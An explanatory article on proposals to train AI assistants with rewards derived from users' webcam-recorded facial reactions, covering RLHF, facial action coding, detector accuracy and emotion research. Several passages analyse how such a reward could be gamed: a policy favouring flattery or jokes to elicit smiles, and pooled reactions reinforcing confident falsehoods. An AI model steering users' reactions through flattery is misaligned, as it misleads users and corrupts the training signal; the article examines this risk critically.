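# Users' facial reactions as a reward signal for AI assistants

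## The proposal and what it assumes

AI assistants such as ChatGPT learn partly from feedback. People judge answers, and training makes the answers they prefer more common. One proposal would take some of that feedback from the user's face. A phone or laptop camera would record smiles, frowns and head movements in response to an answer, software would convert them into a number, and training would make answers with higher numbers more likely.

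For example, a user might ask why a spreadsheet formula returns an error. The assistant writes six paragraphs, and the user frowns around the third. The webcam records the frown, and software classifies it as displeasure and stores a low score with the answer. The user never pressed a feedback button and may not remember frowning, but the next training update makes the assistant slightly less likely to give long answers to short questions like this one.

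### How feedback becomes training

A language model assigns a probability to each possible output y given a prompt x. This distribution is called its policy, often written π(y | x). A reward signal is a number attached to an output, and training changes the policy to raise the average reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this. It gives the model a prompt, has it write responses, rates them by the reward signals, and makes higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. The company combines several signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and liked by users, and the weight on each affects the model's behaviour.

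Training produces far more answers than people could rate, so developers often build a reward model, a second model that predicts the reward an output would earn. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe a simple one from Meta. They took a million examples from conversations with the Meta AI chatbot, marked whether the user had put a heart on each reply, and trained a model to estimate the probability that a reply would get one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model on people's judgements, then shift the policy toward answers the reward model scores highly.

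A facial score could serve directly as the reward for the answer the user had just read. It could also be used as a label to train a reward model that scores new answers. In that case, many users' pooled reactions would affect answers to people who were never filmed.

### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is a judgement that the user gives on purpose, such as a star rating or a thumbs-down. Implicit feedback is evidence of the user's judgement that the user did not give as a rating. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), a study of recommendation feeds, lists viewing, saving and forwarding as examples. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, extend the term to facial expressions, tone of voice and gestures. (Han and colleagues call their hearts implicit too, but a user selects a heart deliberately, which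 makes it explicit on the definition above.)

Developers want implicit feedback mainly because explicit feedback is scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026), a study of gaze and mouse movement, puts the share of users who rate answers at 1 to 3%. It takes that figure from *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), which states it without measuring it. Measured rates are also low. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) searched 40,000 sessions with a Chinese assistant and found 65 explicit dislikes, or 0.16%, against 10,337 cases of users repeating a request. At Meta, hearts appeared on about 0.1% of the chatbot's messages. In a coding assistant, *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) found that thumbs ratings were far sparser than clear sentiment in the messages developers wrote to it. These percentages do not conflict, because they are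 shares of different things (users, sessions, messages). Someone who rates one answer in a thousand still counts as a user who rates.

The few ratings users give may also be misleading. Wang and colleagues note that people who give ratings often hold extreme opinions, and Hong and colleagues point out that rating an answer barely helps users with the task they came to do.

A developer could ask users for feedback more often, but Chang and colleagues warn that frequent requests can lower satisfaction. They cite *Explicit or Implicit Feedback?* (Zhao, Harper and colleagues, 2018). That experiment compared six ways of recommending films and did not vary how often the site asked for ratings, so it only weakly supports this plausible claim. More relevantly, Zhao and colleagues first invited survey answers through a banner, got too few, and switched to a pop-up.

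Facial reactions require no such interruption. Cui and colleagues stress that people produce them anyway, so learning from them adds no work for users. The data are also dense, because a webcam running at 30 frames a second takes 1,800 pictures in a minute of reading. A change of expression at the third paragraph might show where an answer went wrong, which a thumbs-down at the end cannot. Frowns could also provide definite negative examples, which other implicit data lack. A user who does not copy an answer may have disliked it, or may just have had no need to copy it. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) names the lack of definite negative examples as a main obstacle to training reward models on implicit feedback.

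However, Cui and colleagues expect implicit feedback to carry less information than explicit feedback over the same period, and to be harder to interpret. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) also warns that implicit feedback can gather sensitive information, and that by reinforcing what people already do, it may improve their experience at first but worsen it later.

Working systems already cover parts of the proposal. *Aura* (Schuchert and Holz, 2026) describes an assistant that reads the user's face through a webcam while the answer is still appearing. Software estimates whether the user is engaged, confused, frustrated or bored, and the assistant can switch to simpler words, an example or a summary partway through. In a study of 20 people, participants spent an average of 73 seconds per task in conversation with Aura, compared with 93 for GPT-4o and 100 for an unadapted Llama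 3. On the questions that followed, they scored 89 to 90% in every condition. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that reading faces made the difference, because no comparison system changed its style in the same ways without reading the user's face.

Aura also implements only part of the proposal. Its planning component rewards engagement and penalises confusion, frustration and boredom, but Schuchert and Holz fitted that component to conversations generated by GPT-4o. Users' facial expressions influenced the answers but were not used to retrain the model. Hume AI has already advertised a system that goes further. *Emotional intelligence for any application*, its product page for a voice interface, described a system that learns from users' reactions by "optimizing for happiness and satisfaction".

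### From the answer to the reward

For the frown over the spreadsheet to improve the assistant, information about the answer has to survive a chain of steps:

answer quality → perceived quality → felt state → facial movement → detector score → reward

Answer quality is how correct and useful the answer is, whether or not the user can tell. Perceived quality is how good the answer seems to the user at the time. The felt state is what the user feels on reading the answer, the facial movement is what the face then does, and the detector score is the software's measurement of that movement. Each of the last four can fail to reflect the one before it.

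Users cannot react to mistakes they have not noticed. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) retrained small language models each night on the day's attempts that a judge had accepted. In one experiment, the simulated customers saw only the conversation, not the database in which the model was supposed to carry out their requests. The judge, a separate model, read the customers' written reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customers had thanked the assistant. Facial reactions would not have helped, because the customers did not know that anything had gone wrong.

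Users' feelings can also differ from how they judge a response's quality. The spreadsheet user may see at once that the explanation is right, but wince because the error was their own. Han and colleagues found a similar problem with refusals. Users rarely react warmly when an assistant declines a request, even for good reason, so the reward model trained on hearts sometimes gave lower scores to proper refusals.

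The feeling must then show on the face, and it may not. Schuchert and Holz mention users with facial paralysis and users who show little expression. Dissatisfaction can also be hard to detect in what users write. In *Beyond Fluent Responses*, Saito, Numaya and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could detect dissatisfaction with a reply from the user's next message, using 107 ChatGPT dialogues in which users had marked the replies that dissatisfied them. The best method that used only that message scored 33.1% on a measure where random guessing scores 17.8%. A facial movement that does appear may have more than one cause. Cui and colleagues list satisfaction, encouragement, amusement and frustration as possible meanings of a smile.

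Next, the detector has to register the movement correctly. Some systems output emotion labels, and others output action units, which are coded movements such as a pull of the lip corners. Cui and colleagues point out that natural reactions often include slight movements lasting under half a second, which software trained on posed or exaggerated faces can miss.

Finally, the system has to assign the score to the output, or the part of it, that caused the reaction. This is the problem of credit assignment. It is difficult because reactions follow events after a varying delay and sometimes anticipate them, and the user may be frowning at something else, such as a message from a colleague. If the user frowns at the third paragraph because of something in the first, training penalises the wrong passage.

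These failures alone do not rule out the proposal. Suppose each of the five arrows had a correlation of 0.8, with linear relations and independent errors. The correlation between answer quality and reward would be 0.8⁵, or about 0.33, so a single reaction would be a poor measure of quality. But developers would pool many reactions, which reduces random error. If one reaction indicated the better of two answers only 60% of the time, the majority of 101 independent reactions would indicate it about 98% of the time. Noisy reactions from every user could therefore well be more useful than a precise measure that almost nobody provides.

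Pooling reactions from many users does not correct errors that the users share. If most people who read a confident, false answer are pleased with it, collecting more reactions only strengthens the reward for the falsehood. So the frequency of failure at each arrow matters less than whether the failures push the reward in the same direction for most users. Kongsilp's results give some idea of the harm this could do. Across 97 two-week runs on a simulated shopping site, models with a larger share of failed attempts among their training examples tended to end up worse (a rank correlation of −0.81).

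### What "involuntary" can mean

Facial reactions are appealing partly because they seem involuntary, and therefore more honest than ratings. "Involuntary" can mean several things. A reaction may be spontaneous, as when a user laughs at an unexpected joke. It may be deliberate but not intended for the machine, as when a user grimaces to amuse a friend. It may also be hard to suppress, so that it shows even when the user tries to keep a straight face. Many everyday reactions are spontaneous but still easy to hold back.

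Cui and colleagues wanted unintended signals, so they told participants only that the study was recording their reactions for research. Earlier experimenters had asked people to teach the machine with their faces. It would be difficult to keep reactions unintended in a product whose users know what the camera is for, because a user who learns that frowning shortens the answers can frown on purpose. *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* reports that people now deliberately change once-natural behaviour to steer their recommendation feeds.

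Even if users could not fake their facial reactions, the assistant could still influence those reactions through what it says. A compliment or a joke can bring out a sincere smile that doesn't show whether the formula now works. The user might not notice this influence. When Schuchert and Holz asked their 20 participants whether any of the systems had changed style partway through an answer, nobody reported a change, although Aura had made such changes to relieve confusion and boredom. A policy trained to produce smiles would instead come to favour whatever produces them, including flattery.

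### Goodhart's law

A proxy is a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters, as a user's smiles might be used in place of the quality of an answer. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it.

For example, on the film website MovieLens, Zhao and colleagues gave some users recommendations based on predicted star ratings, and others recommendations based on predicted actions, such as clicking on a film or adding it to a wishlist. Under the action-based system, visits to the site's browsing pages rose from about 42 to 73 per user over a month. The share of front-page views that led to a positive action rose from 7.4% to 14.7%, and the share that led to a negative action, such as a low rating or a click on "not interested", rose from 2.0% to 5.2%. Users' reported satisfaction did not change significantly, and across the experiment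 the people who browsed more tended to be less satisfied.

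## Recording and coding facial movement

Before the spreadsheet user's frown can affect training, software has to turn the video of it into numbers. Most such software uses the Facial Action Coding System (FACS), a notation that psychologists devised for coding faces by eye. Paul Ekman and Wallace Friesen published it in 1978, drawing on work by the anatomist Carl-Herman Hjortsjö, and released the current edition with Joseph Hager in 2002. Coders use it to describe visible facial movement in terms of anatomy. FACS itself includes no emotion labels (Cohn and De la Torre, 2014, *Automated Face Analysis for Affective Computing*).

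### Action units

An action unit (AU) is a facial movement that a trained observer can tell apart from other facial movements. Some units involve a single muscle, and others involve a few muscles that act together. Cohn and De la Torre count 33 to 44 units, depending on the edition of the coding system.

AU4, the brow lowerer, is the main part of a frown. It pulls the brows down and together, and often creases the skin between them. AU12, the lip corner puller, draws the corners of the mouth up and back. AU6, the cheek raiser, lifts the cheeks, narrows the eyes and wrinkles the skin beside their outer corners. AU7, the lid tightener, also narrows the eyes but doesn't cause those wrinkles.

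A coder who sees AU6 and AU12 together writes 6+12. The code means only that the cheeks and lip corners rose, though many people call this a Duchenne smile and take it as a sign of real enjoyment. Cohn and De la Torre note that the same smile conveys embarrassment when the person lowers the head and turns it aside. Combinations can also be hard to code. For example, a broad AU12 pushes the cheeks up by itself. *Children's Nonverbal Displays of Winning and Losing* mentions that the 2002 manual has stricter criteria for AU6 when AU12 is present.

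Coders grade intensity as A (trace), B (slight), C (marked), D (severe) or E (maximum). A barely visible frown is coded 4A. Software usually replaces the letters with a scale from 0 (absent) to 5, which treats the steps as equal although they are unequal in the manual.

### How well human coders agree

Learning FACS takes about 50 to 100 hours of self-study, according to the Paul Ekman Group's *Facial Action Coding System*. Certification requires a test on 34 video clips. The group's *FACS Final Test Instructions* tell candidates to grade the intensity of every action unit and to ignore any movement already present in the first frame unless it grows stronger.

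Trained coders agree well, though not on everything. In *A psychometric evaluation of the Facial Action Coding System*, two certified coders independently scored people's reactions to smells, social stress and cues for nicotine craving. They showed good to excellent agreement on whether a movement occurred, how strong it was and when it happened. The two coders in the study of children's smiles reached intraclass correlations (where 1 is perfect agreement) of 0.83 for AU6 and 0.86 for AU12.

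Frame-by-frame agreement is harder to reach. *Naturalistic Emotion Decoding From Facial Action Sets* reports a mean kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, with much weaker agreement on AU20 (stretching the lips sideways). In *Mapping spontaneous facial expression in people with Parkinson's disease*, the coders had to settle AU14 (dimpling the corners of the mouth) by consensus. Such disagreements also affect software, because developers use human codes to train and test it.

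Human coding is also far too slow for training an assistant. For *Smiling doctor, satisfied patient*, a coder needed about 20 hours to code one seven-minute medical consultation. At that rate, a 73-second conversation with Aura, the face-reading assistant that Schuchert and Holz tested, would take about three and a half hours to code.

### From video to a score

Automatic coding works in steps. *OpenAHBU* (Wu, Huo and colleagues, 2026) describes the parts of a historical example, OpenFace 2.0, a free toolkit from 2018.

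1. The software finds the face in each frame. OpenFace 2.0 uses a neural network for this.
2. It locates landmarks, which are points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. OpenFace 2.0 also estimates the angle of the head and the direction of gaze.
3. It aligns the face, rotating and scaling the picture to a standard position. Otherwise, leaning toward the screen would look like a change of expression.
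4. It estimates the action units in each frame. OpenFace 2.0 combines the geometry of the landmarks with a summary of the edges in the image, which helps it register wrinkles. It reports whether each of 18 action units is present and how intense 17 of them are.
5. It subtracts the person's resting face.
6. It pools the frames into one score for the answer, or for part of it.

The fifth step matters because some people's brows sit low at rest, which software can score as a permanent slight frown. If *a*ₜ is the estimated intensity of AU4 in frame *t*, and *b* is the same person's resting value, the useful measure is the difference, *a*ₜ − *b*. A developer could estimate *b* from a neutral picture requested from each user or from the median of the session. The median fails when someone frowns through most of a difficult task, because the frown then becomes the baseline.

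Pooling can also erase a reaction. Suppose a user reads an answer for 40 seconds, and AU4 rises from a resting value of 1.0 to 2.4 for 1.5 of those seconds. At 30 frames a second, 45 of the 1,200 frames show a change of 1.4. The mean change over the whole answer is only about 0.05. The maximum change is 1.4, which preserves the frown, but a single misread frame can determine the maximum, so it makes sense to smooth the series first.

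### Current tools and their accuracy

Researchers usually grade action-unit detectors by F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported movements that are real) with recall (the share of real movements that the software reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If software reports AU4 in 100 frames and is correct in 70 of them, but misses it in 30 other frames where it is present, then precision, recall and F1 are all 70%.

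Some recent detectors are vision-language models, which take pictures as well as text. In *Facial-R1*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, on 300 examples of reasoning about faces, then applied reinforcement learning. The reward was the F1 score of the action units the model named, plus a point for the right emotion label and a point for the right format. This reward trains the model to code faces and doesn't depend on how anyone reacts to its answers. Finally, they had the model generate more training examples and repeated the process. On DISFA, a collection of spontaneous expressions, F1 rose from 22.1% for the original model to 73.1%. Without the reinforcement learning, it reached 54.3%.

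*DIME* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on 20 million face pictures. The model learns to fill in hidden patches in two pictures of the same person and to reproduce the direction of the difference between the pictures. The person's fixed features cancel out in that difference, leaving changes such as a slightly raised mouth corner. The largest DIME model has the best laboratory scores in the table below, which gives average F1 scores in percent.

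| System | BP4D (laboratory) | DISFA (laboratory) | Aff-Wild2 (everyday video) | CASME II (micro-expressions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFace 2.0 | 69.5 | 48.0 | 32.8 | 18.9 |
| OpenFace 3.0 | 27.8 | 73.1 | 40.0 | 6.5 |
| OpenAHBU | 67.4 | 73.5 | 52.6 | 32.1 |
| GPT-4o, no face training | 59.5 | 56.5 | – | – |
| Facial-R1 | 67.4 | 73.1 | – | – |
| DIME, largest model | 73.2 | 74.7 | – | – |

The OpenFace and OpenAHBU figures come from Wu, Huo and colleagues, the GPT-4o and Facial-R1 figures from Wu, Shen and colleagues, and the DIME figures from Yu and colleagues. The groups divided the data differently, so small differences between their figures mean little. The drop on everyday video is large, however, and users' webcam footage is more like everyday video than laboratory recordings. The OpenFace 3.0 results also show that a good score on one collection can be a poor predictor of the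 score on another.

Average scores also obscure a difference between smiles (AU12) and frowns (AU4). The largest DIME model had F1 scores of 88.6% for smiles and 71.5% for frowns on BP4D, and 89.5% and 59.0% on the related BP4D+. The gap was smaller on DISFA, at 80.2% and 76.6%. F1 tends to be lower for rarer movements, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the frowns that would give developers definite negative examples seem harder to detect than smiles.

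A developer could also buy the measurement from Hume AI, whose *Expression Measurement API* accepts a live stream of camera frames. For each face, it can return probabilities for 48 named expressions and 27 visible descriptions, such as "smile". It does not list action units, although the older version documented in Hume AI's *Facial expression* offered them as an option. The company's main evidence that it measures faces accurately is that its model agreed with experts' intensity ratings better than the models it was compared with. Hume AI tested the models on synthetic faces, so the result is weak evidence of accuracy for tired users in poor light.

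### Posed and spontaneous faces

Software trained or tested on actors may do worse on people who are reading. In *Human and machine validation of 14 databases of dynamic facial expressions*, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) found that posed expressions were easier to classify by emotion than spontaneous ones and showed more typical combinations of action units for each emotion.

It is less clear whether posing makes the individual movements easier to detect. BP4D and DISFA both contain spontaneous expressions, while CK+ is older and largely posed. All six toolkits that Wu, Huo and colleagues tested scored between 17% and 30% on CK+, lower than they did on BP4D. But the CK+ test set had only 145 images, and the result may reflect peculiarities of the collection.

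Unscripted conversation is a more relevant test. *Spontaneous facial expression in unscripted social interactions can be measured automatically* (Girard, Cohn and colleagues, 2015) compared software with human coders frame by frame. The mean Matthews correlation was 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is moderate to strong agreement, and probably good enough for a signal that developers would pool over many users.

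### Differences between groups of users

Girard and colleagues also found that, with few exceptions, detection differed little by gender and ethnicity. It also differed little by average image brightness. These results are reassuring, but they cover only one system from 2015, and brightness is an imperfect measure of skin tone because it also depends on lighting. Age could also cause errors, because permanent creases between the brows or beside the eyes resemble the wrinkles that help software detect AU4 and AU6.

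The standard benchmarks are too small to show whether newer detectors are equally accurate across demographic groups. BP4D has 41 people and DISFA has 27, too few to estimate accuracy for a group such as older women with dark skin. A developer would have to test the detector on its own users. If the software missed half the frowns in one group, that group's displeasure would count for less in training, however many reactions the developer collected.

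### Light, glasses, speech and typing

Cohn and De la Torre list several conditions that make automatic coding harder, including turned heads, large head movements, partly covered faces and the lip movements of speech. Lighting also changes how skin texture appears in the image. Glasses are a likely problem for AU4 and AU6 in particular, because frames and reflections can hide the brows and the outer corners of the eyes.

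FACS has separate rules for speech. Coders mark talking as AU50 and do not score parted lips or a dropped jaw (AU25 to AU27) while it lasts. They score certain other mouth movements only if they outlast a syllable or peak during a pause, and the test clips have sound so that coders can judge this. Software that receives silent video cannot check the movements against the words, so a voice assistant would need to combine the video with audio or discard the frames in which the user speaks.

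When a user looks down at the keyboard, the face tilts away from the camera and the brows appear closer to the eyes, much as they do in AU4. If alignment does not fully correct for this, the software may record a frown every time someone starts to type. Pooling would not remove these false frowns, because they would occur most often after answers that prompt a follow-up question.

A developer could drop frames with an extreme head angle or a hand over the face without necessarily losing much data. In the conversations Girard and colleagues studied, fewer than 6% of frames could be coded by people but not by the software. That figure does not include frames that the software coded wrongly.

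### Micro-expressions

A micro-expression is a facial movement so brief that people easily miss it. Researchers commonly set the upper limit on its length at half a second, though some use a fifth, and the shortest last about a twenty-fifth of a second. Micro-expressions attract interest because some psychologists think they reveal feelings a person is trying to hide.

A camera that takes a picture every *T* seconds will capture a movement lasting *d* seconds in at least one frame with probability *d*/*T*, or with certainty if *d* is longer than *T*. At 30 frames a second, a movement lasting 1/25 of a second appears in one or two frames. Hume AI's older interface analysed three frames a second by default, which would catch that movement about 12% of the time and a movement lasting 1/5 of a second 60% of the time. Webcams often lengthen the exposure in dim rooms, which blurs fast movement,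 and video compression can remove faint wrinkles.

One or two frames of a movement are also poor evidence, even when the camera records them. Cohn and De la Torre note that people rely on motion to recognise subtle expressions. According to the FACS test instructions, very brief or very weak movements may be almost impossible to find in slow motion until the coder has spotted them at normal speed. Software that treats each frame separately cannot use motion as a cue. The best toolkit in Wu, Huo and colleagues' comparison scored only 32.1% on CASME II, even though that dataset's videos were recorded in a laboratory. A reward based on ordinary webcams would therefore have to rely on larger and slower movements.

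### Electromyography

Facial electromyography (EMG) records the electrical activity of muscles through electrodes on the skin. Unlike camera-based coding, it can register contractions too weak to move the face visibly. *Spontaneous Facial Actions Map onto Emotional Experiences in a Non-social Context* notes, however, that the electrodes make the setting unnatural and pick up muscle tension indiscriminately.

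EMG can also measure the timing of a movement precisely. *Human perception and biosignal-based identification of posed and spontaneous smiles* found that the two kinds of smile differed in size and in how quickly they began and ended. These differences distinguished the smiles more reliably than the Duchenne marker, which also appeared in posed smiles.

Few people would wear electrodes to use a chatbot, but developers could use EMG to help check how well their software codes facial movement from video. According to *Electromyographic Validation of Spontaneous Facial Mimicry Detection Using Automated Facial Action Coding*, most studies of automatic coding have compared it with human coders or with labelled sets of expressions. Both depend on what people can see. A small study with electrodes could estimate how many reactions to an assistant's answers never become visible.

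### Movements or emotion labels

After measuring a user's facial movements, a developer must still choose whether to base the reward on the movements themselves or on emotion labels derived from them.

Emotion labels are convenient because a developer can give "satisfaction" a positive weight and "anger" a negative one without collecting any data on what users thought of the answers. This assumes that the labels fit the user's state and that each emotion has the same value in every task. The Noldus *FaceReader methodology note* describes a commercial program that uses a preset rule to calculate whether a person's state is positive or negative. The rule counts "happy" as the only positive expression, and "sad", "angry", "scared" and "disgusted" as negative. If the program labels a user's frown of concentration as anger, a correct and absorbing explanation will lower the score.

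Emotion scores also depend on observers' opinions. Hume AI's *Expression Measurement API FAQ*, written for the older version, says that a score reflects how likely an average person would be to describe the expression with that word, and warns that the scores are "not a direct readout" of experience. Benchmarks for emotion labels have the same limitation. Facial-R1 matched the annotators' labels for 92.1% of the pictures in the RAF-DB collection and 65.2% in AffectNet, but neither figure measures how often the label matched what the person felt.

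Researchers can record raw facial movements and leave the interpretation for later. *Neural mechanisms for emotional contagion and spontaneous mimicry of live facial expressions* used OpenFace and ordinary Logitech cameras to record 17 action units without attaching emotion names, and instead asked participants to rate the intensity and pleasantness of the emotion. For an assistant, a developer could record action units alongside independent judgements of the answers, then fit a reaction mapping, a learned function from facial movement to an estimate of reward. The developer might find that AU4 accompanies bad answers in casual conversation but careful reading in spreadsheet work.

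Using raw movements still requires assuming that the relation between movement and judgement holds for people and tasks outside the sample, and learning that relation takes more data than assigning weights to a few emotion words. But errors are easier to trace, because a FACS coder can check the video to see whether the user's brows came down but cannot tell from the video alone whether the user was displeased. Raw movements are therefore the better input for a developer who can collect independent judgements of at least some answers. Without such judgements, a developer would have to trust the emotion labels.

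## What a facial movement says about the person

Even if the software correctly records that the spreadsheet user's brows came down, the user's feelings are still uncertain. Psychologists have argued for decades about how much a face can reveal. Some regard facial movements as expressions of emotion, others mainly as signals that people use to influence one another. The disagreement matters for AI assistants because a user alone at a laptop may have strong feelings but nobody to signal to.

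### Four views of facial expression

Basic emotion theory, developed mainly by Ekman, holds that a small number of emotions evolved together with characteristic facial expressions. The usual list is happiness, sadness, anger, disgust, fear and surprise. For example, happiness tends to raise the cheeks and lip corners (AU6 and AU12), and anger to lower the brows (AU4). The theory's supporters expect expressions to vary around a typical pattern, as *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) explains, so a happy person may not smile. People may also suppress or exaggerate an expression to follow display rules, the social norms about what feelings to show.

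Ekman's best-known evidence comes from Papua New Guinea, where he and Friesen asked people from a community without writing to show how they would look in situations such as the death of a child. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (Gallant, Mazerolle and colleagues, 2026) reports that Americans recognised the intended emotions with high accuracy and that the Papua New Guineans reliably recognised posed American faces. Adults correctly name about 80% of the expressions in a standard set of photographs, according to *Representations of facial expressions since Darwin*. But *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* describes two studies in northern Tanzania that found little evidence of universal recognition. Even complete agreement about posed faces would show only that people share an idea of what anger looks like, not that angry people usually make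 that face.

Alan Fridlund proposed the behavioural ecology view and later developed it with Carlos Crivelli. On this view, people use facial displays to influence others. A smile may invite someone to carry on and a scowl may warn them to stop, whatever the person making the face feels. The best evidence for this view is that people smile more in company even when they are no happier.

Constructionists doubt that an emotion such as anger has one typical facial expression. They treat "anger" as a name for many different episodes, in which a person might scowl, laugh or keep a straight face depending on the situation. In *The Great Expressions Debate*, Scarantino (2015) questioned James Russell, who defended this position, as well as Fridlund and two basic emotion theorists, Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro.

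Barrett and colleagues give the fullest statement of the constructionists' evidence, although their review addresses the popular belief that faces reveal emotions rather than Ekman's theory itself. They found that people do smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But the faces people make in a given emotion vary substantially between cultures, situations and individuals, and a scowl often reflects something other than emotion, such as concentration. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, researchers coded photographs of actors responding to detailed scenarios. Of 13 categories of emotion, only fear, happiness and surprise had even moderately consistent and distinctive faces. Photographs leave out timing, however, so the performances themselves may have been easier to tell apart.

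A fourth group, led by Alan Cowen and Keltner, uses statistics on large collections of faces to find how many expressions there are and how they blend into one another. In a study in *Nature*, they used neural networks to look for 16 types of expression in 6 million videos from 144 countries. Each type was associated with its own set of contexts, such as weddings, fireworks or sporting competitions, and these associations were 70% preserved across 12 world regions (quoted in MindBlog, 2020). This is strong evidence that faces vary systematically with the situation, but weaker evidence about feelings, because the researchers did not ask the people in the videos what they felt.

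In a later study, *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* (2024), Cowen's group did ask viewers what they felt. The study covers 45,231 facial reactions to 2,185 videos, mostly by viewers in North America, Europe and Japan. Facial movements predicted at least 12 dimensions of the feelings viewers reported, which suggests that reducing a face to "positive" or "negative" discards information. Cowen founded Hume AI, so he has a commercial interest in the question.

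### How often feelings show on the face

A facial movement can be poor evidence of a feeling even when the feeling reliably produces it. If happy people nearly always smiled, but embarrassed, polite and frustrated people did too, a smile would reveal little about happiness. The probability that a happy person smiles, P(smile | happy), would be high, but the probability that a smiling person is happy, P(happy | smile), might be low. Software that scores faces needs P(happy | smile), because it observes the smile and must infer the feeling. Experiments more often measure P(smile | happy), because researchers can show people a funny film and count the smiles.

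*Do Emotions Result in their Predicted Facial Expressions* (Durán and Fernández-Dols, 2021) combined the results of such experiments for the six classic emotions. The complete predicted expression accompanied the emotion only 13% of the time on average in studies that used FACS to look for it. Including partial expressions and other ways of measuring them raised the figure to 23%. Disgust produced its expected face most often and surprise least often. The intensity of the reported emotion correlated with the intensity of the expression at 0.30 on average.

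Pocket's *Facial expressions do not reveal emotions* reports that angry people scowl, at least partially, about 35% of the time. Barrett and colleagues treat rates of 70 to 90% as strong support for the popular belief and rates of 20 to 39% as weak support. By that standard, the evidence for complete expressions is less than weak.

Witkower, Rule and Tracy (2023), in *Emotions Do Reliably Co-Occur With Predicted Facial Signals*, drew the opposite conclusion from the same data. They point out that the association is up to 1.5 times the average effect in social psychology and larger than 76% of the effects in earlier meta-analyses of personality and social psychology. They also object to Durán and Fernández-Dols's main analysis of happiness, which left out studies of amusement and studies that compared the same person at different moments. They expect that including these studies would strengthen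 the association.

The two sides disagree more about how strong the correlation must be than about the data. A correlation of 0.30 is large for social psychology, where many causes affect every outcome. But it means that differences in reported emotion account for only about 9% of the variation in expression, so a single expression is a poor guide to how one user feels. A company that pools thousands of reactions might still find the association useful. The objection about comparing the same person at different moments is especially relevant to assistants, which could compare each user's reaction with that user's earlier ones to control for how expressive the person is.

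None of these figures measures how often people who make an expression feel the matching emotion. A complete disgust expression might appear in only one in eight episodes of disgust and still be strong evidence of disgust, if people almost never make that face when they aren't disgusted.

### Why a smile is weak evidence

Bayes' rule connects the two kinds of probability. For a user who is either satisfied or dissatisfied with an answer, it gives:

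P(satisfied | smile) = P(smile | satisfied) × P(satisfied) / P(smile)

Suppose, as an invented example, that 60% of answers satisfy the user. Users smile at 30% of the satisfying answers and at 20% of the unsatisfying ones, out of politeness, embarrassment or amusement at the mistake. Of 1,000 answers, the 600 satisfying ones produce 180 smiles and the 400 unsatisfying ones produce 80. Satisfied users therefore account for 180 of the 260 smiles, or 69%. Seeing a smile raises a developer's estimate of the chance that the user is satisfied only from 60% to 69%.

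The table compares the smile with a rarer expression that satisfied users make ten times as often as dissatisfied ones.

| What the camera records | Rate when satisfied | Rate when dissatisfied | Chance that the user is satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smile | 30% | 20% | 69% |
| No smile | 70% | 80% | 57% |
| Rare, specific expression | 5% | 0.5% | 94% |

The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is how often an expression appears when users are satisfied divided by how often it appears when they are dissatisfied. The ratio is 1.5 for the smile and 10 for the rare expression. The rare expression is much better evidence, but it would follow only about 3% of answers. A developer therefore has to choose between the rare expression and the more common but less informative smile, or find a way to combine them.

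Smiles have many causes, even according to researchers who believe in characteristic expressions. Barrett and colleagues reproduce a table of 18 mental states and their action units that Keltner and others published in 2019. AU12, the smile movement, appears in six of them: amusement, contentment, coyness, embarrassment, happiness and interest. AU4, which lowers the brow in a frown, appears in anger, confusion, fear, pain and sadness. In the table, other movements distinguish these states. Confusion combines the lowered brow with narrowed eyelids and a tilted head, while anger combines it with wide eyes and tight lips. Software that scores only smiles and frowns ignores these other movements.

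Many pleasant feelings do not produce a distinctive smile. *More than just smiling* (2026) examined 22 positive emotions and found 13 distinguishable facial patterns. Only eight of the emotions had distinctive patterns that included smiling, and five, including admiration, had no specific facial pattern. Gratitude and relief, which the spreadsheet user might well feel when the formula works, shared a pattern of raised eyebrows and chins. Interest went with horizontal head movement, whereas the 2019 table describes it as raised eyebrows and a slight smile. Because these descriptions of interest differ, a developer should be wary of assigning a fixed reward to it.

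Pooling reactions can make up for weak evidence, but it may take a lot of data. With the invented rates above, users would smile 26% of the time at an answer that satisfied 60% of them, and 28% of the time at an answer that satisfied 80%. A developer would need about 7,700 reactions to each answer for an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. A large company could collect that many reactions to a general style of answer, but rarely to one particular answer. And if the less satisfying answer had a friendlier tone that made everyone three percentage points more likely to smile, it would get the higher score.

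### Smiling in real and imagined company

Company can increase smiling without increasing happiness. In *Sociality of Solitary Smiling*, Fridlund (1991) showed 64 students a 13-minute film of babies, playful animals and a comedy sketch. He measured their smiles with electrodes over the cheek muscles, but told them the electrodes recorded brain activity. A quarter came alone and watched alone. The others each brought a friend. Some watched beside the friend, and some watched alone, believing the friend was either taking psychological tests or watching the same film in another room.

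| Where the friend was | Cheek-muscle activity, left / right (log scale) | Reported happiness (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No friend came | 1.20 / 1.33 | 58.1 |
| Supposedly taking tests nearby | 1.28 / 1.32 | 60.8 |
| Supposedly watching the film elsewhere | 1.44 / 1.43 | 53.6 |
| Watching beside the student | 1.45 / 1.44 | 65.4 |

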